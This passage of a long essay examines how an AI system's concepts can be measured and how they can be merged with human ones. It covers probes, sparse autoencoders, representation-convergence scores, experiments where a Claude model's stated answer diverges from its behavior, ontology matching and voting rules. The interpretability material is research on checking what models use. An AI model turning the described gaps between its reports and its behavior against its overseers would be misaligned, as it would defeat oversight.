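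A probe may also recover information that the network encodes but doesn't use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models, notes this limit and also that a probe measures only the concept a researcher has specified. Unused information is enough if the villagers only want to know whether the grove is standing. If they are relying on the system itself to avoid harming the grove, the information also has to affect the system's behavior.

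A low score doesn't prove that the concept is missing. In the earlier version of Bob's model where a private coin flip hides T, the model's two variables together determine T exactly, but a linear probe on them can be right in at most three of the four possible cases.

### Splitting activations into features

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need a concept to look for. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite each list of activations a as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

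a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N.

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. For any one photograph, most of the z's are zero. In a common version, training minimises

‖a − Σ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|,

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. The dictionary usually has many more entries than there are activations. This makes sense if the network stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. Three directions can share a flat plane, for example, if only one of them is ever active at a time. After training, a researcher looks at the inputs that activate each entry and tries to label it.

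A good score means that the dictionary reconstructs the activations accurately from a few entries, but it doesn't establish that the network itself uses those entries as units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats them as candidates that need further evaluation, and notes that researchers choose the dictionary's size without knowing the true number of features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. If every old wood in the training photographs had a grove, "old" and "grove" would probably end up as one entry.

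In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionary size matters. They inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and found that some carried information the smaller one lacked. They also trained another autoencoder on the larger dictionary and found that the larger dictionary's entries often broke down into combinations of entries from a smaller dictionary, so they weren't basic units.

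The wood example shows how this can happen. Suppose "old" and "grove" are perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary with an entry for each describes an old wood with a grove using two entries of strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A larger dictionary can add a combined entry, "old wood with a grove", which describes the same wood with a penalty of about 1.4λ, so training favors it. Someone searching the larger dictionary for a single grove entry might then find the concept divided among several entries.

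The measured translation loss therefore depends partly on the dictionary. If its only relevant entry is "old", the villagers' translated utility keeps 4 of the original 13 units of variance. Adding an accurate entry for the grove would keep all 13 without any change to the network. The dictionary's training objective may also matter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes objectives that require good reconstruction at several dictionary sizes and others that target the effect on the model's behavior, and there is no reason to expect them all to produce the same features.

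Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, unless researchers find a better way to identify the units. This is sensible advice for one researcher, but two parties with opposed goals may disagree about which task the dictionary should suit. The system's owners might be content with a dictionary that has no unit for a grove.

### Do good networks converge?

Such disputes would matter less if all good networks came to organise the world in the same way. Researchers test this by giving two networks the same inputs and comparing which inputs each network places close together. They can't compare activations one by one, because the hundredth activation in one network doesn't correspond to the hundredth in another.

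The *mutual nearest-neighbor* score takes each input's k nearest neighbors in each network and averages the fraction of neighbors that the two lists share. *Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares the two networks' similarities between all pairs of inputs, and equals 1 when they match apart from scale.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data and objectives differ. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more neighbors in common, meaning they agreed more about which images were similar. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models given Wikipedia images with language models given the captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the neighbor score reached only about 0.16 out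 of 1. The paper leaves open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the comparison on 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. With ten neighbors per image, unrelated networks would have a score of 10/1023, or about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is therefore well above chance, even though it means fewer than two neighbors in ten match.

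CKA is harder to interpret because its chance level rises with the number of activations per input, which makes wide networks look similar even if they have nothing in common. Many studies also compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected both problems by shuffling the data many times, so that images no longer went with their own captions, and recomputing the final score each time. If τ is the score that only about 5 percent of shuffles exceed, a raw score s becomes

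(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 when τ is 0.5.

The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and corrected CKA did not increase systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks' representations are becoming more alike in which inputs are neighbors, but not in the distances between them.

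Researchers now dispute the second half of that conclusion. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the trend in CKA can disappear because of how the correction treats the best match over layers, so networks may still be converging globally. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that CKA and neighbor overlap differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. Researchers also disagree widely about the hypothesis as a whole. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations.

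Agreement about neighbors would help the villagers with some goals. If the system places a new wood among woods they call old, they can reasonably call it old too. Agreement about neighbors is less useful for a goal such as keeping a wood close to its present condition, which depends on distances.

Convergence also can't supply information a network never receives. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that longer, more detailed captions made language models' representations more similar to those of vision models. They expect convergence only among systems that have to perform many tasks well. The monitoring system performs one task, and its photographs may not show the grove.

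### Concepts that people lack

A machine may also have concepts that people have no word for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered the game by playing against itself. Four top grandmasters got better at solving positions that exemplified these concepts after the researchers showed them examples.

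This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn a machine's concepts, but four players are a small sample. A grandmaster might also improve by finding a rule of thumb that works in similar positions, without acquiring AlphaZero's concept. Chess is also an unusually favorable case. The players and the program already share the board, the pieces and the aim of winning, so the players only had to learn a new way of grouping states they could already describe. Nagel raised the possibility of concepts that people can't learn, and we can't tell from this study how many of AlphaZero's concepts are like that.

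In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people need. A good new word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to carry precise information. As a proof of concept, they introduced one word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes them more varied.

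These words are easy to check because anyone can count how long a response is. A word for a machine concept that people had never thought of would be harder to check. The villagers could assign points to it in their utility function, but they might mean something different by it than the concept the system acts on. A new word helps a compromise only if both sides can find cases that test whether they apply it in the same way.

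### What a language model can put into words

Measurement is still useful with a language model, even though we can ask it what distinctions it makes, because its answers would leave some out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives some idea of which ones.

The study's method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a direction in the model's activations for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that word or fragment at that point or later. Typically only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at any moment. The researchers call the part of the activations that a few such directions can describe the *J-space*.

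To test whether the J-space affects what Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports, they recorded the model's activations just before it answered requests such as "Tell me about soccer", and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each resulting vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside contained only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. In the main test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two items, for example replacing soccer's with rugby's, put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 percent.

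Another experiment used probes for an unspoken step in the model's reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Across 90 such prompts, the J-space part of a probe held roughly 10 to 15 percent of its variance. Swapping that part for the same part of another concept's probe changed the answer to match the new concept in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space. Most of what a probe detects may therefore have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

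The model also uses information that doesn't enter the J-space. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, but no number for the width appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how wide the lines were, numbers appeared there and the model answered "46". Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65", but the same replacement had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

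Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes another example that separates report from behavior even more clearly. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

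An intact model would rarely contradict itself so plainly. Still, the experiments suggest that a model can rely on a distinction that an open question about its categories wouldn't reveal. Someone translating a language model's goal should therefore ask about particular distinctions and observe what the model does when those distinctions change.

The study is weaker evidence about concepts that a model can't put into words, because line width has a name and the model stated it correctly when asked. The lens also has directions only for single words and fragments, so the readout may miss a concept that takes a whole sentence to explain, even if the model could explain it. The researchers found that features outside the J-space are mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping, but there may be exceptions. The main results come from one model, although the researchers confirmed the important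 ones on two others.

### High agreement without the grove

All these scores tend to weight a distinction by how much it varies in the data, not by how much a party cares about it. Suppose the villagers describe every wood by 20 independent yes-or-no features, each true half the time, and the system has 19 of them. In a large sample, CKA between the two descriptions is √(19/20), or about 0.97. Correcting for chance would barely change this, because the agreement on the 19 features is real. If the missing feature is the grove, the score is nearly perfect even though the villagers lose 6 of their 10 points.

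Some evidence suggests that real networks can look alike and still differ in ways that matter. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they were most similar in how they process inputs, but that this similarity didn't extend to the computations that turn inputs into answers. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training. The paper attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture, though the effect of network width on CKA could also account for some of it. A high score therefore doesn't show that two models have learned the same concepts, since the untrained models had learned nothing.

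### Comparing the rankings of plans

A compromise needs a more direct test. The party whose goal was translated could rank a few plans in its own terms, and the parties could then compare that ranking with the one its translated utility gives. The translation fails the test if it reverses a preference or turns it into a tie. The table shows this test for the villagers.

| Pair of plans | Gap in the villagers' own terms | Gap after translation | Same ranking? |
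|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep" over "clear" | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| "Thin" over "clear" | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| "Keep" over "thin" | 6 | 0 | No |

Two of the three pairs pass, but the pair that decides the compromise fails. It fails even though the villagers' own scores and translated scores have a correlation of 0.80 across the three plans, which would satisfy the minimum of 0.70 that Fayers and Hays suggest for health questionnaires.

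Nobody can rank tens of thousands of plans, so it matters which ones people check. If a translation gets one pair in twenty wrong, checking 59 random pairs gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. However, a planner searches for plans with high translated scores, which favors plans whose scores are too high, so the plan it proposes is more likely to be misranked than a random one. It makes sense to start by comparing the proposed plan with its closest rivals. In the wood, the first such comparison might be "thin" against "keep".

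The check relies on the party's forecasts, so a wrong forecast can hide a bad translation. If the villagers wrongly believed that thinning would spare the grove, they would score "keep" and "thin" equally, as the translation does. The translation would then pass the check, and the grove would be lost. As a precaution, the villagers could visit woods that foresters have already thinned, so that they rank results they have seen.

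A translation can also pass the test for the wrong reason, as it would with the records in which the plan could be identified from its cost. The villagers would discover the problem only by checking plans that have the same effects but different prices.

A pair that fails the check doesn't always change the outcome. Translating the system's goal into the villagers' terms fails on the same pair, yet the compromise is still "keep". A failure is a reason to score the plans involved again in each party's own terms before acting. The check is a proposal, and nobody seems to have tried it on a trained network yet.

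## Combining several ontologies into one

The villagers' translated goal fails this check because the planner can score only states described in the system's vocabulary. If the two parties first built a vocabulary that contained the terms of both, neither would have to rewrite its goal. They could then bargain over outcomes that both can describe, which the weighted sum and the Nash product require. Computer scientists have worked on combining ontologies for more than twenty years, mostly so that databases can exchange records. Their methods show how much work it takes to build a common vocabulary and what it can leave out.

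### Finding which terms correspond

The first step is *alignment*, which means finding terms in two ontologies that have the same or closely related meanings. In the wood example, the villagers' "old wood" corresponds to the system's old canopy class, but "grove" has no counterpart.

Each year, the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) compares programs that align ontologies. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025), the latest full report, covers 20 participants and 12 tracks, each with its own test cases. In one track, programs must match 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy with 3,304 classes of human anatomy. The organizers compare each program's output with a reference list of correct pairs. *Precision* (P) is the share of proposed pairs that are correct, *recall* (R) is the share of reference pairs that the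 program finds, and the *F-measure* is 2PR/(P + R). If a program proposes ten pairs, eight of them correct, and the reference list has sixteen pairs, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F-measure is about 0.62.

Many correct pairs are easy to find because both ontologies use the same name, so the anatomy track also reports recall without them. Programs can do badly when there are no names to compare. OAEI (2025) describes a pharmacogenomics track where programs had to match whole records that link items such as drugs and genetic factors. Three entries produced nothing because of runtime errors. Some versions of LogMap, another entrant, matched individual drugs or genetic factors, but none matched any whole records. The organizers connect this to the records' lack of labels. The features a neural network learns usually have no labels either, so these programs would probably struggle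 to match them with human words.

Language models may help match terms whose names differ. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes a matcher built on such models, which first entered the OAEI in 2025, taking part in eight tracks. But a language model also needs some text to work from.

As with the similarity scores for neural networks, a perfect score is possible despite a large gap between the ontologies. A program that matched "old wood" with the old canopy class and proposed no other matches would have a precision, recall and F-measure of 1, even though the grove has no counterpart.

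People also disagree about which pairs are correct. One version of the reference list for a track on conference organization scores each pair by the fraction of people who accepted it. In one evaluation that uses this list, a pair counts as correct if its score is at least 0.5. Another track simulates a user who answers the program's questions and makes random errors up to 30 percent of the time. In a negotiation, the errors might not be random. The system's owners would gain if "grove" were matched with the old canopy class, because thinning would then appear to give the villagers everything they wanted.

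### Bridging axioms

A list of matching pairs is often not enough to combine two ontologies. *Ontology Translation on the Semantic Web* (Dou, McDermott and Qi, 2004) gives an example from two small bibliography ontologies, one from Yale and one from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). Both have a class called "Article", but CMU's covers journal articles and conference papers, while Yale's covers only journal articles and puts conference papers in a separate class that can't overlap with it. If someone declared the two "Article" classes identical and also, correctly, counted Yale's conference papers as articles in CMU's sense, every Yale conference paper would be a journal article, which Yale's ontology rules out.

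Both ontologies also have a property called "booktitle". At CMU, it relates a book to its title. At Yale, it relates a paper to the title of the book in which the paper appeared. Dou and colleagues connect the two with a *bridging axiom*, a logical rule that uses terms from both ontologies. Slightly simplified, it reads:

yale:booktitle(a, t) if and only if there is a proceedings p such that a appeared in p and cmu:booktitle(p, t).

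The OntoMerge system uses a merged ontology that contains all the concepts and axioms of both sources, plus a set of bridging axioms. Prefixes distinguish the two meanings of "booktitle", so both ontologies can keep the term. To translate a fact, the system draws conclusions from it in the merged ontology and keeps only those expressed in the target vocabulary. For example, a Yale record gives one paper the booktitle "Proceedings of CVPR'96". CMU's ontology can't attach that title to a paper, so the system creates a new object, "proc38", makes it the proceedings in which the paper appeared, and gives it the title.

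In one test, OntoMerge translated 21,164 facts about European royalty into 26,956 facts in another genealogy ontology in 59 seconds. In another, it started with 7,564 facts about the geography of Afghanistan and translated the 4,611 about airports and other geographic features into 4,014 facts for drawing a map. These counts are a poor measure of how much information survived. The original data listed the name, location and four-letter code of Jalalabad's airport separately, but the translation turns all three into labels on a point. The merged ontology keeps the distinction between them, which is lost only when OntoMerge drops everything outside the map's vocabulary.

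A planner that worked in the merged ontology would therefore lose less than one that translated everything into one party's terms. Suppose the monitoring system distinguishes two canopy classes and three levels of cost, which gives it six states, and the villagers' ontology has four. Critch's side-by-side model would have ten states, each belonging to one party. The merged ontology has 24, one for each combination of a monitoring state and a village state. A bridging axiom that makes a wood old exactly when its canopy is in the old class reduces these to 12. Both utility functions apply to all 12 states, so neither needs translating.

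The planner would still have to predict which of these states each plan leads to, and the system's model contains nothing about groves. If the planner used the even chance from past records, an old canopy would be worth 7 to the villagers on average, as in their translated utility, and "thin" would win again. The villagers therefore have to provide a way to forecast what happens to the grove, in addition to the term for it.

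Bridging axioms can also contain beliefs that a party might dispute. One of the genealogy ontologies records only that a person is a spouse in a family, while the other records husbands and wives. OntoMerge's rule makes any male spouse in a married family its husband. Dou and colleagues also give the rule that a family has only one husband as an example of a typical axiom. If a record showed two men married to each other, these two rules together would imply that they are the same man.

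Dou and colleagues think that people will have to write bridging axioms for the foreseeable future, and they estimate that developing and debugging a merged ontology usually takes days. In a footnote, they add that the hardest cases might require experts to bargain over what their notations mean. Parties with opposed goals might therefore have to negotiate a shared vocabulary before they could bargain over the wood.

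### Choosing the common ontology by vote

If the parties can't agree on what the common ontology should contain, they could vote. Porello and Endriss (2014) study this option in *Ontology merging as social choice*, using the tools that economists use to analyze elections. They represent an ontology as a set of formulas. Some formulas relate concepts to each other, such as "a mother is a female parent", and others apply a concept to an object, such as "this wood is old". Each party picks a consistent set of formulas from a common list, and an aggregation rule combines these sets into one.

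The framework makes an *open world assumption*, so leaving out a formula doesn't count as denying it. A party that includes nothing about groves has stated no opinion on them. Most earlier work on voting over logical statements treated rejecting a statement as accepting its negation.

The *union* rule accepts every formula that at least one party includes. The *absolute majority* rule accepts a formula if more than half of the parties include it. Union can obviously produce contradictions, since one party may include what another denies. Porello and Endriss show that majority rule can too, using four concepts, C₁ to C₄. Their example is abstract, but we can read C₁ as "old", C₂ as "has a grove", C₃ as "protected" and C₄ as "open to felling". Three parties agree that a wood is protected exactly when it is old and has a grove, and that no protected wood is open to felling. They then vote on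 one particular wood:

| | Old | Has a grove | Protected | Open to felling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Party 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Party 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The collective ontology is inconsistent even though each party's own ontology is consistent. A majority accepts that the wood is old and a majority accepts that it has a grove, which together make it protected, but a majority also accepts that it is open to felling.

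Majority rule can produce an inconsistent ontology when three formulas contradict each other only when taken together. If two formulas each have a majority, at least one party must have included both, and since that party's ontology is consistent, the two can't contradict each other. But three formulas can each have a majority without any party accepting all three. Porello and Endriss prove that, when the parties agree on how the concepts are related, majority rule always produces a consistent ontology if and only if every contradiction among the remaining formulas can be traced to at most two of them.

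### What no voting rule can do

One might hope for a better rule. Porello and Endriss list some conditions that it could meet:

- *Anonymity*: the rule treats all parties alike.
- *Neutrality*: if exactly the same parties include two formulas, the rule accepts both or neither.
- *Independence*: whether the rule accepts a formula depends only on which parties include it.
- *Semantic unanimity*: whatever follows from every party's ontology also follows from the collective one.
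- *Groundedness*: the rule accepts only formulas that some party included.

Union is provably the only rule that meets all five conditions. Without groundedness, one other rule meets the remaining four. It accepts every formula on the list, whether or not anyone included it.

A small case shows why majority rule fails. Three parties agree that "old", "ancient" and "venerable" mean the same thing. The first calls the wood old, the second calls it ancient and the third calls it venerable. Each word has only one supporter, so majority rule accepts none of them, and the collective ontology omits the wood's age even though all three parties agree on it. A similar case exists for any rule that requires more than one supporter, so a rule that meets the conditions has to accept every formula with at least one.

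Suppose a rule for combining ontologies must produce a consistent collective ontology, and must include any formula that some party proposed and that follows from what the group has accepted. If the rule must also satisfy anonymity and weakened versions of neutrality and independence, it can accept a formula only when every party's ontology includes it.

### A concept that only one party has

Both unanimity and majority rule would remove the grove from the common ontology. Suppose a timber merchant joins the village and the monitoring system, and only the villagers include the formula "this wood has a grove". The formula fails with one supporter out of three, even though neither of the others denied it. The system has no variable for groves, and the merchant has never thought about them. With only two parties, a majority means both of them, so any concept that only one party has fails.

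Taking the union of the ontologies keeps the grove, but it can introduce a contradiction. Suppose the villagers add that every tree in the grove is centuries old, while the merchant's records list no tree in the wood as older than eighty years. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. The combined ontology would therefore be useless to a planner, because it would imply both that thinning saves the grove and that thinning destroys it.

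Porello and Endriss also describe a compromise between these rules, the *support-based procedure*. It goes through the formulas in order of how many parties included them, and accepts each one that doesn't contradict those already accepted. It would accept the villagers' formula that the wood has a grove, because nothing contradicts it.

The procedure violates independence, because it can stop accepting a formula when a contradictory one gains supporters. It also violates neutrality, because it needs a way to break ties. In the four-concept example, "old", "has a grove" and "open to felling" each have two supporters. If "open to felling" comes last, the procedure rejects it and the wood is protected. If "open to felling" comes first, the procedure rejects one of the other two and the wood can be felled. A party that controls the order of tied formulas can decide the outcome.

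All of these rules assume that the parties already share a vocabulary, as Porello and Endriss state. If the villagers write "old wood" and the system writes "canopy class 2", nobody can count their votes together or tell whether the two conflict. The vocabularies have to be aligned before the vote, and any mistake in the alignment carries over into it.

### Weakening instead of deleting

When a vote produces a contradiction, the simplest repair is to delete one of the formulas involved. *Axiom weakening* replaces it with a less demanding formula. Porello, Troquard and colleagues, in *Repairing Socially Aggregated Ontologies Using Axiom Weakening*, give the example of three left-wing leaders who vote on what counts as a left-wing policy. A majority accepts each of these formulas:

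1. Every left-wing policy raises wages.
2. Every left-wing policy raises welfare.
3. No policy raises both wages and welfare.

Together they imply that no policy can be left-wing. The repair uses a *reference ontology*, a consistent set of formulas that shows which concepts are more general than others. In this case, it includes the formula that everything that raises wages reduces inequality. Replacing "raises wages" with the more general "reduces inequality" turns the first formula into "every left-wing policy reduces inequality". The three formulas are now consistent, and a policy that raises welfare but not wages can count as left-wing. None of the leaders voted for the new formula, but it follows from what each of them voted for, because the reference ontology also includes the formula that everything that raises welfare reduces inequality.

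The result depends heavily on the reference ontology. If that ontology doesn't include a concept, the concept can only be generalized to the most general one, which applies to everything. Weakening "this wood has a grove" would then produce "this wood has something in it", which is no better than deleting the formula. If the reference ontology classed groves as stands of trees, the result would be "this wood has a stand of trees". That would still be true after thinning, but it wouldn't help the villagers, whose 6 points depend on the grove itself.

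### Voting against taking turns

*Two Approaches to Ontology Aggregation Based on Axiom Weakening* (Porello, Troquard and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of using this repair. In the first, agents vote and a program then weakens formulas at random until the result is consistent. In the second, agents take turns adding their favorite remaining formula to the common ontology. If a formula would cause a contradiction, they weaken it until it fits. In both cases, the reference ontology is a consistent subset of the original list, chosen according to the agents' rankings of the formulas.

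The researchers used seven ontologies from BioPortal, an online collection for biomedicine. They made each one inconsistent 250 times by adding axioms. Each time, they gave every agent a random ranking of the formulas and a consistent set of its highest-ranked ones. They measured satisfaction in two ways. An agent's *tolerant* score is the share of its own formulas, including class relationships that follow from them, that also follow from the collective ontology. The *strict* score is also lowered by anything in the collective ontology that doesn't follow from the agent's own formulas. If an agent has ten formulas and the collective ontology contains all ten plus five unrelated ones, the tolerant score is 1 and the strict score is 10/15, or about 0.67.

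| Ontology | Tolerant, turns | Tolerant, voting | Strict, turns | Strict, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dcmitype | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| elig | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| gco | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| icd11 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| pgxo | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| pseudo | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| ptrans | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Taking turns had the higher tolerant score in all seven cases, but only by 0.01 to 0.03. Voting had the higher strict score by 0.05 to 0.13, because a majority can keep out formulas that only a few agents want. Both methods did better than deleting formulas at random or accepting only those every agent accepted, except that on one ontology (pseudo) taking turns was not significantly different from random deletion.

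The tolerant score seems more suitable for a compromise between ontologies. Adding the grove to the common vocabulary would lower the monitoring system's strict score, even though it takes nothing away from the system. Taking turns also helps a party that has a concept of its own. The villagers could put the grove first, and the formula would be added without being weakened as long as it didn't contradict anything already included.

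But the experiment is a limited guide to real negotiations. Because the rankings were random, no group of agents consistently cared about something the others ignored. The scores are averages, which can hide one very dissatisfied agent, and they count every formula equally. If the villagers had ten formulas and lost only the one about the grove, their tolerant score would be 0.9, about as high as those in the table.

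### Combining states instead of formulas

Economists have recently approached the problem through preferences. In *Collective State Spaces*, Kiguchi, Hayashi and Takeoka (2025) ask how a group should build a state space when its members care about different circumstances. In their example, a company's chief executive must combine the views of several divisions. The car division cares whether gasoline or hydrogen engines will win, and the artificial intelligence division cares whether Google or Apple will.

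They infer each person's states from the options that person wants to keep open. Someone who buys both ice cream and apple pie for tomorrow's lunch may prefer ice cream if it is sunny and pie if it rains. Person i's value for a menu X is

Uᵢ(X) = Σₛ πᵢ(s) · max uᵢ(x, s),

where πᵢ(s) is the probability of state s and the maximum is over the options x on the menu. A state here is a circumstance that affects how the person ranks the options.

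Kiguchi and colleagues prove that if a group never needs an extra option that none of its members would ever need, every collective state is a copy of a single person's state. The condition seems reasonable, but it means that in each state the group follows one person's tastes and ignores everyone else's.

The condition fails because it rules out compromise. Suppose two people each have only one state. The first values options A, B and C at 10, 0 and 9, and the second values them at 0, 10 and 9. If a menu already contains A and B, neither person gains from adding C, because each prefers an option already there. But C has the highest total value, 18 compared with 10 for A or B, so the group should want it.

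Kiguchi and colleagues replace the condition with four others. Roughly, they are:

- The group doesn't need an extra option if one person never finds it better than everything on the menu, and all the others never find it better than anything on the menu.
- If people will disagree strongly enough about the options on the menu, the group values adding some compromise between them.
- If everyone prefers committing to one option over committing to another, so does the group.
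- The group doesn't need to keep two options open if each person already knows that each of the two will be as good as an agreed best option or as bad as an agreed worst one.

Under their technical assumptions, these conditions hold exactly when the collective state space contains every combination of individual states, so none is dropped. The group's utility in each combination is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with the same weights throughout, and each person's own probabilities stay the same. The company has four collective states, which pair "gasoline" or "hydrogen" with "Google" or "Apple".

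The number of collective states can become very large. Ten parties with four states each would have more than a million. The theorem also doesn't determine how likely each combination is. If the car division gives gasoline a probability of 60 percent and the other division gives Google 50 percent, "gasoline and Google" can have any probability between 10 and 50 percent. Translated utility depends on the same kind of missing information.

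Every combination of the parties' states must also have some chance of occurring. If "old wood" and "old canopy" were separate states of two parties, the group would have to allow for an old wood with a young canopy, so the parties would have to align their states first. They must also share a set of options, because everyone's menus contain lotteries over the same outcomes. The village and the system could use the three plans as the shared outcomes. If both already know how they will score each plan, each has only one state, and the result is again a weighted sum of their scores.

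### Can similar ontologies be merged at all?

In *Merging ontologies requires interlocking institutional worlds*, Colomb and Ahmad (2007) argue that even very similar ontologies generally can't be merged, with an exception for systems of institutional facts that interlock. An *institutional fact*, in the philosopher John Searle's sense, is true because people treat it as true. For example, a piece of paper is a banknote because people accept it as money. In *A framework of an ontology server for enhancing interlocking institutional worlds' integrity*, Ibrahim, Colomb and Ahmed (2015) describe interlocking institutional worlds as organizations that interact to achieve a business goal.

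A buyer's "purchase" and a seller's "sale" can be merged because a single transaction creates both. Two universities may each have a class called "student" with nearly the same definition, but being a student at one doesn't make anyone a student at the other. Merging the classes would make each university seem to have students it had never admitted.

The anatomy track at OAEI supports the argument. The heart class in the mouse ontology corresponds to the heart class in the human one, but no organ belongs to both. Merging the ontologies by treating these classes as identical would make every mouse heart a human heart. Two ontologies can therefore have thousands of good correspondences and still not describe a common set of things.

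OntoMerge is harder to reconcile with Colomb and Ahmad's claim. Dou and colleagues merged an ontology of airports with one for maps, and the two shared mainly latitude and longitude, which don't depend on any institution. The claim is therefore too strong if merging only means putting both vocabularies into one consistent system and adding rules to connect them. It is more convincing if merging means replacing both vocabularies with one that serves both parties equally well, since the map's vocabulary could represent Jalalabad's airport only by treating its name and its code as the same kind of label.

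The wood is a mixed case. The villagers' "old wood" matches the system's old canopy class because old trees have wide crowns, so a disease that thinned the crowns could break the match. The list of plans is more secure because both parties have agreed on what "option two" means. That agreed meaning is the kind of interlocking fact that Colomb and Ahmad have in mind, and it helps explain why the parties could compromise over plans before they had a common description of the results.

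### Comparing the procedures

The table compares the procedures, assuming that the parties have already aligned their terms.

| Procedure | Main cost | Is the result consistent? | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging axioms | Experts have to write the rules | Only if the rules fit both ontologies | Nothing, until someone translates into one vocabulary |
| Union | Very little | Often not | Nothing |
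| Absolute majority | A vote on every formula | Not if three or more formulas can conflict | Anything with too few supporters, even if nobody objects |
| Support-based procedure | A vote, a tie-breaking order and repeated consistency checks | Yes | Formulas that conflict with earlier ones in the order |
| Voting, then weakening | A vote, a reference ontology and repeated repairs | Yes | Minority formulas, and detail in the weakened ones |
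| Taking turns, with weakening | Full rankings and a reference ontology | Yes | Detail, mostly in formulas that come late |
| Collective state space | The number of states multiplies | Yes, but it may include impossible combinations | No individual states |

Ensuring consistency can be slow. For the logic that Porello and colleagues use, the time needed to find the best reference ontology can grow exponentially with the size of the list. This hardly matters for a village with three plans, but it could matter for an ontology with hundreds of thousands of classes, as some medical ontologies have.

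For the wood, it seems best to keep both vocabularies, connect the two descriptions of its age with a bridging axiom, and use the support-based procedure for any disputed formulas. Majority rule is the worst choice for a party with unusual concepts, because it can drop them even when no one objects to them. The other parties may have good reasons to reject a formula that conflicts with their own, but keeping a concept that conflicts with nothing requires little more than an extra variable in the planner's model.

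## What human settlements kept and lost in translation

Adding a variable for the grove would help the villagers only if it captured what they value about the grove. During a long dispute over a dam in Arizona, federal planners added variables for a Native American community's losses, but many people in the community still thought the planners had misrepresented them. By contrast, New Zealand's Parliament wrote into law a people's own description of their relationship with a river.

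### The dam at Fort McDowell

For more than 40 years, the U.S. Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that builds dams, planned to put Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in central Arizona. The dam was meant to give Phoenix more water and better flood protection, but it would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to about 400 people, most of them Yavapai. *Legally Mediated Identity* (Espeland, 1994) reconstructs the dispute from fieldwork, interviews and archives. Espeland worked for a year as a social analyst on the bureau's own study, so she saw its methods firsthand, though her sympathies are clearly with the Yavapai.

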